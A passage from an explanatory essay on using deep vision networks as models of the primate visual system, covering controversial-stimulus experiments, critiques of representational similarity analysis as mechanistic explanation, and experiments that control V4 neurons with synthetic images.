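where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7. The four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.7, just below the 0.75 that the team required. They started with random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so their answers are evidence against at least one.

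The team first compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit was to be present, and they could rate every digit low if they saw only noise. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. The best model overall was a generative one, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for a new image.

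A second experiment compared seven models that recognize objects in small photographs. Sixty people took part, in two groups that saw different sets of controversial images. The best model overall was trained both to do ordinary classification and to learn which images are likely to occur. It did better than a classifier with the same architecture, so the architecture can't explain its advantage. But this model also refined its representation of each image in 20 steps before answering, so its training may not be the only reason it did better.

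Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative process, but their evidence is mixed. On the controversial object images alone, the combined model was not significantly better than classifiers trained to resist misleading changes. On ordinary images of digits, ordinary classifiers matched people better than the generative models did, and on ordinary images of objects, a classifier first trained on ImageNet matched people best. No model reached the noise ceiling in either the digit or the object experiment.

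With ten categories, the method allows 90 combinations for each pair of models, but with ImageNet's 1,000 categories it would allow almost a million, so researchers would have to test a sample. The same idea could help them choose between encoding models. In the example of the curved and glossy objects, a rival model based only on curvature would predict no response to the glossy image without curves. Recording the neuron's response to that image would be enough to choose between the two models.

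### Control and mechanism

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo described their control of V4 as a practical test of causal "understanding". Philosophers of science have questioned how much such control or a similarity score can reveal about mechanism. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić starts from the view that a model explains a mechanism only if its parts and their relations correspond to parts and causal relations in the brain. On this view, the correspondence must also involve the features that make object recognition possible.

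Grujičić argues that RSA can't establish this, because the result depends on which distance researchers use. Distances based on correlation ignore the average strength of a population's response, while Euclidean distances don't. The right choice therefore depends on whether later brain areas use that strength to tell objects apart, which researchers seldom check. In a 2014 study, Ramírez and colleagues scanned a human face-selective area while people saw faces turned to five angles. The results fit neurons that each prefer one angle better than neurons that respond equally to mirror-image angles when the distance was based on correlation, but fit both equally well when it was Euclidean.

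Two systems can also match in geometry but represent different things, since one might rely on shape and the other on texture. Grujičić therefore concludes that current vision networks don't explain how the brain recognizes objects. They don't even offer a useful account of how it might, because the same network supports different accounts depending on which distance measure researchers use.

Defenders have a good answer to the point about distances. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that a model can leave out most biological detail and still explain a mechanism, provided it captures the essential features. Researchers can test which features are essential. Grujičić suggests checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also perform similarly, and Bo and colleagues have since run a test of this kind on vision models. If two systems match under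 both types of distance, the choice of distance matters much less. But this does not answer the point about shape and texture. To address that, researchers need stimuli that separate the two.

Grujičić and Illari think that experiments that intervene on neural activity improve on similarity scores but do not yet provide an explanation. Showing a monkey a synthetic image establishes that the image causes a response in V4, and that the model captures this relation well enough to be used to control the response. The experiment does not trace the response's later effects. Later areas might not use the activity of the targeted sites, and firing above normal levels may play no part in ordinary vision. Control can still be valuable without an explanation. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019) reports Bashivan's suggestion that a good model of the neurons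 involved in emotion could help treat disorders.

Sexton and Love (2022) worked in the other direction, converting brain recordings into activity for one layer of a vision network. They replaced the layer's own activity with this converted activity and checked whether the network still named the object correctly, which tests whether the brain activity contains information the network can use. They found that every area along the object-recognition pathway matched late layers best, while other studies, including Bashivan's, had matched earlier areas with earlier layers. Grujičić and Illari take this conflict as a sign that neither method has established which part of the brain performs which operation.

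The two results may be compatible. Most of V4's activity could resemble that of an intermediate layer while a small part, perhaps due to feedback from higher areas, carries information about categories. An encoding model's score would depend mainly on the larger part, while Sexton and Love's method could detect the smaller one. They proposed a similar explanation.

The strongest argument for using designed stimuli to study mechanism is that a model with the wrong mechanism should eventually make a wrong prediction. In the simulated zebrafish, for example, a model with the wrong connections predicted activity accurately until the stimuli changed. Current vision models still fall far short of this standard, because they predict responses at many V4 sites poorly and their metamers are unrecognizable. Even a model that passed every such test might not have the brain's mechanism, because different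 circuits can produce the same responses to every image. To distinguish these circuits, researchers would have to intervene in them. For example, they could silence V4 sites while a monkey identifies objects, switch off the corresponding units in a network, and compare the errors that the monkey and the network make.
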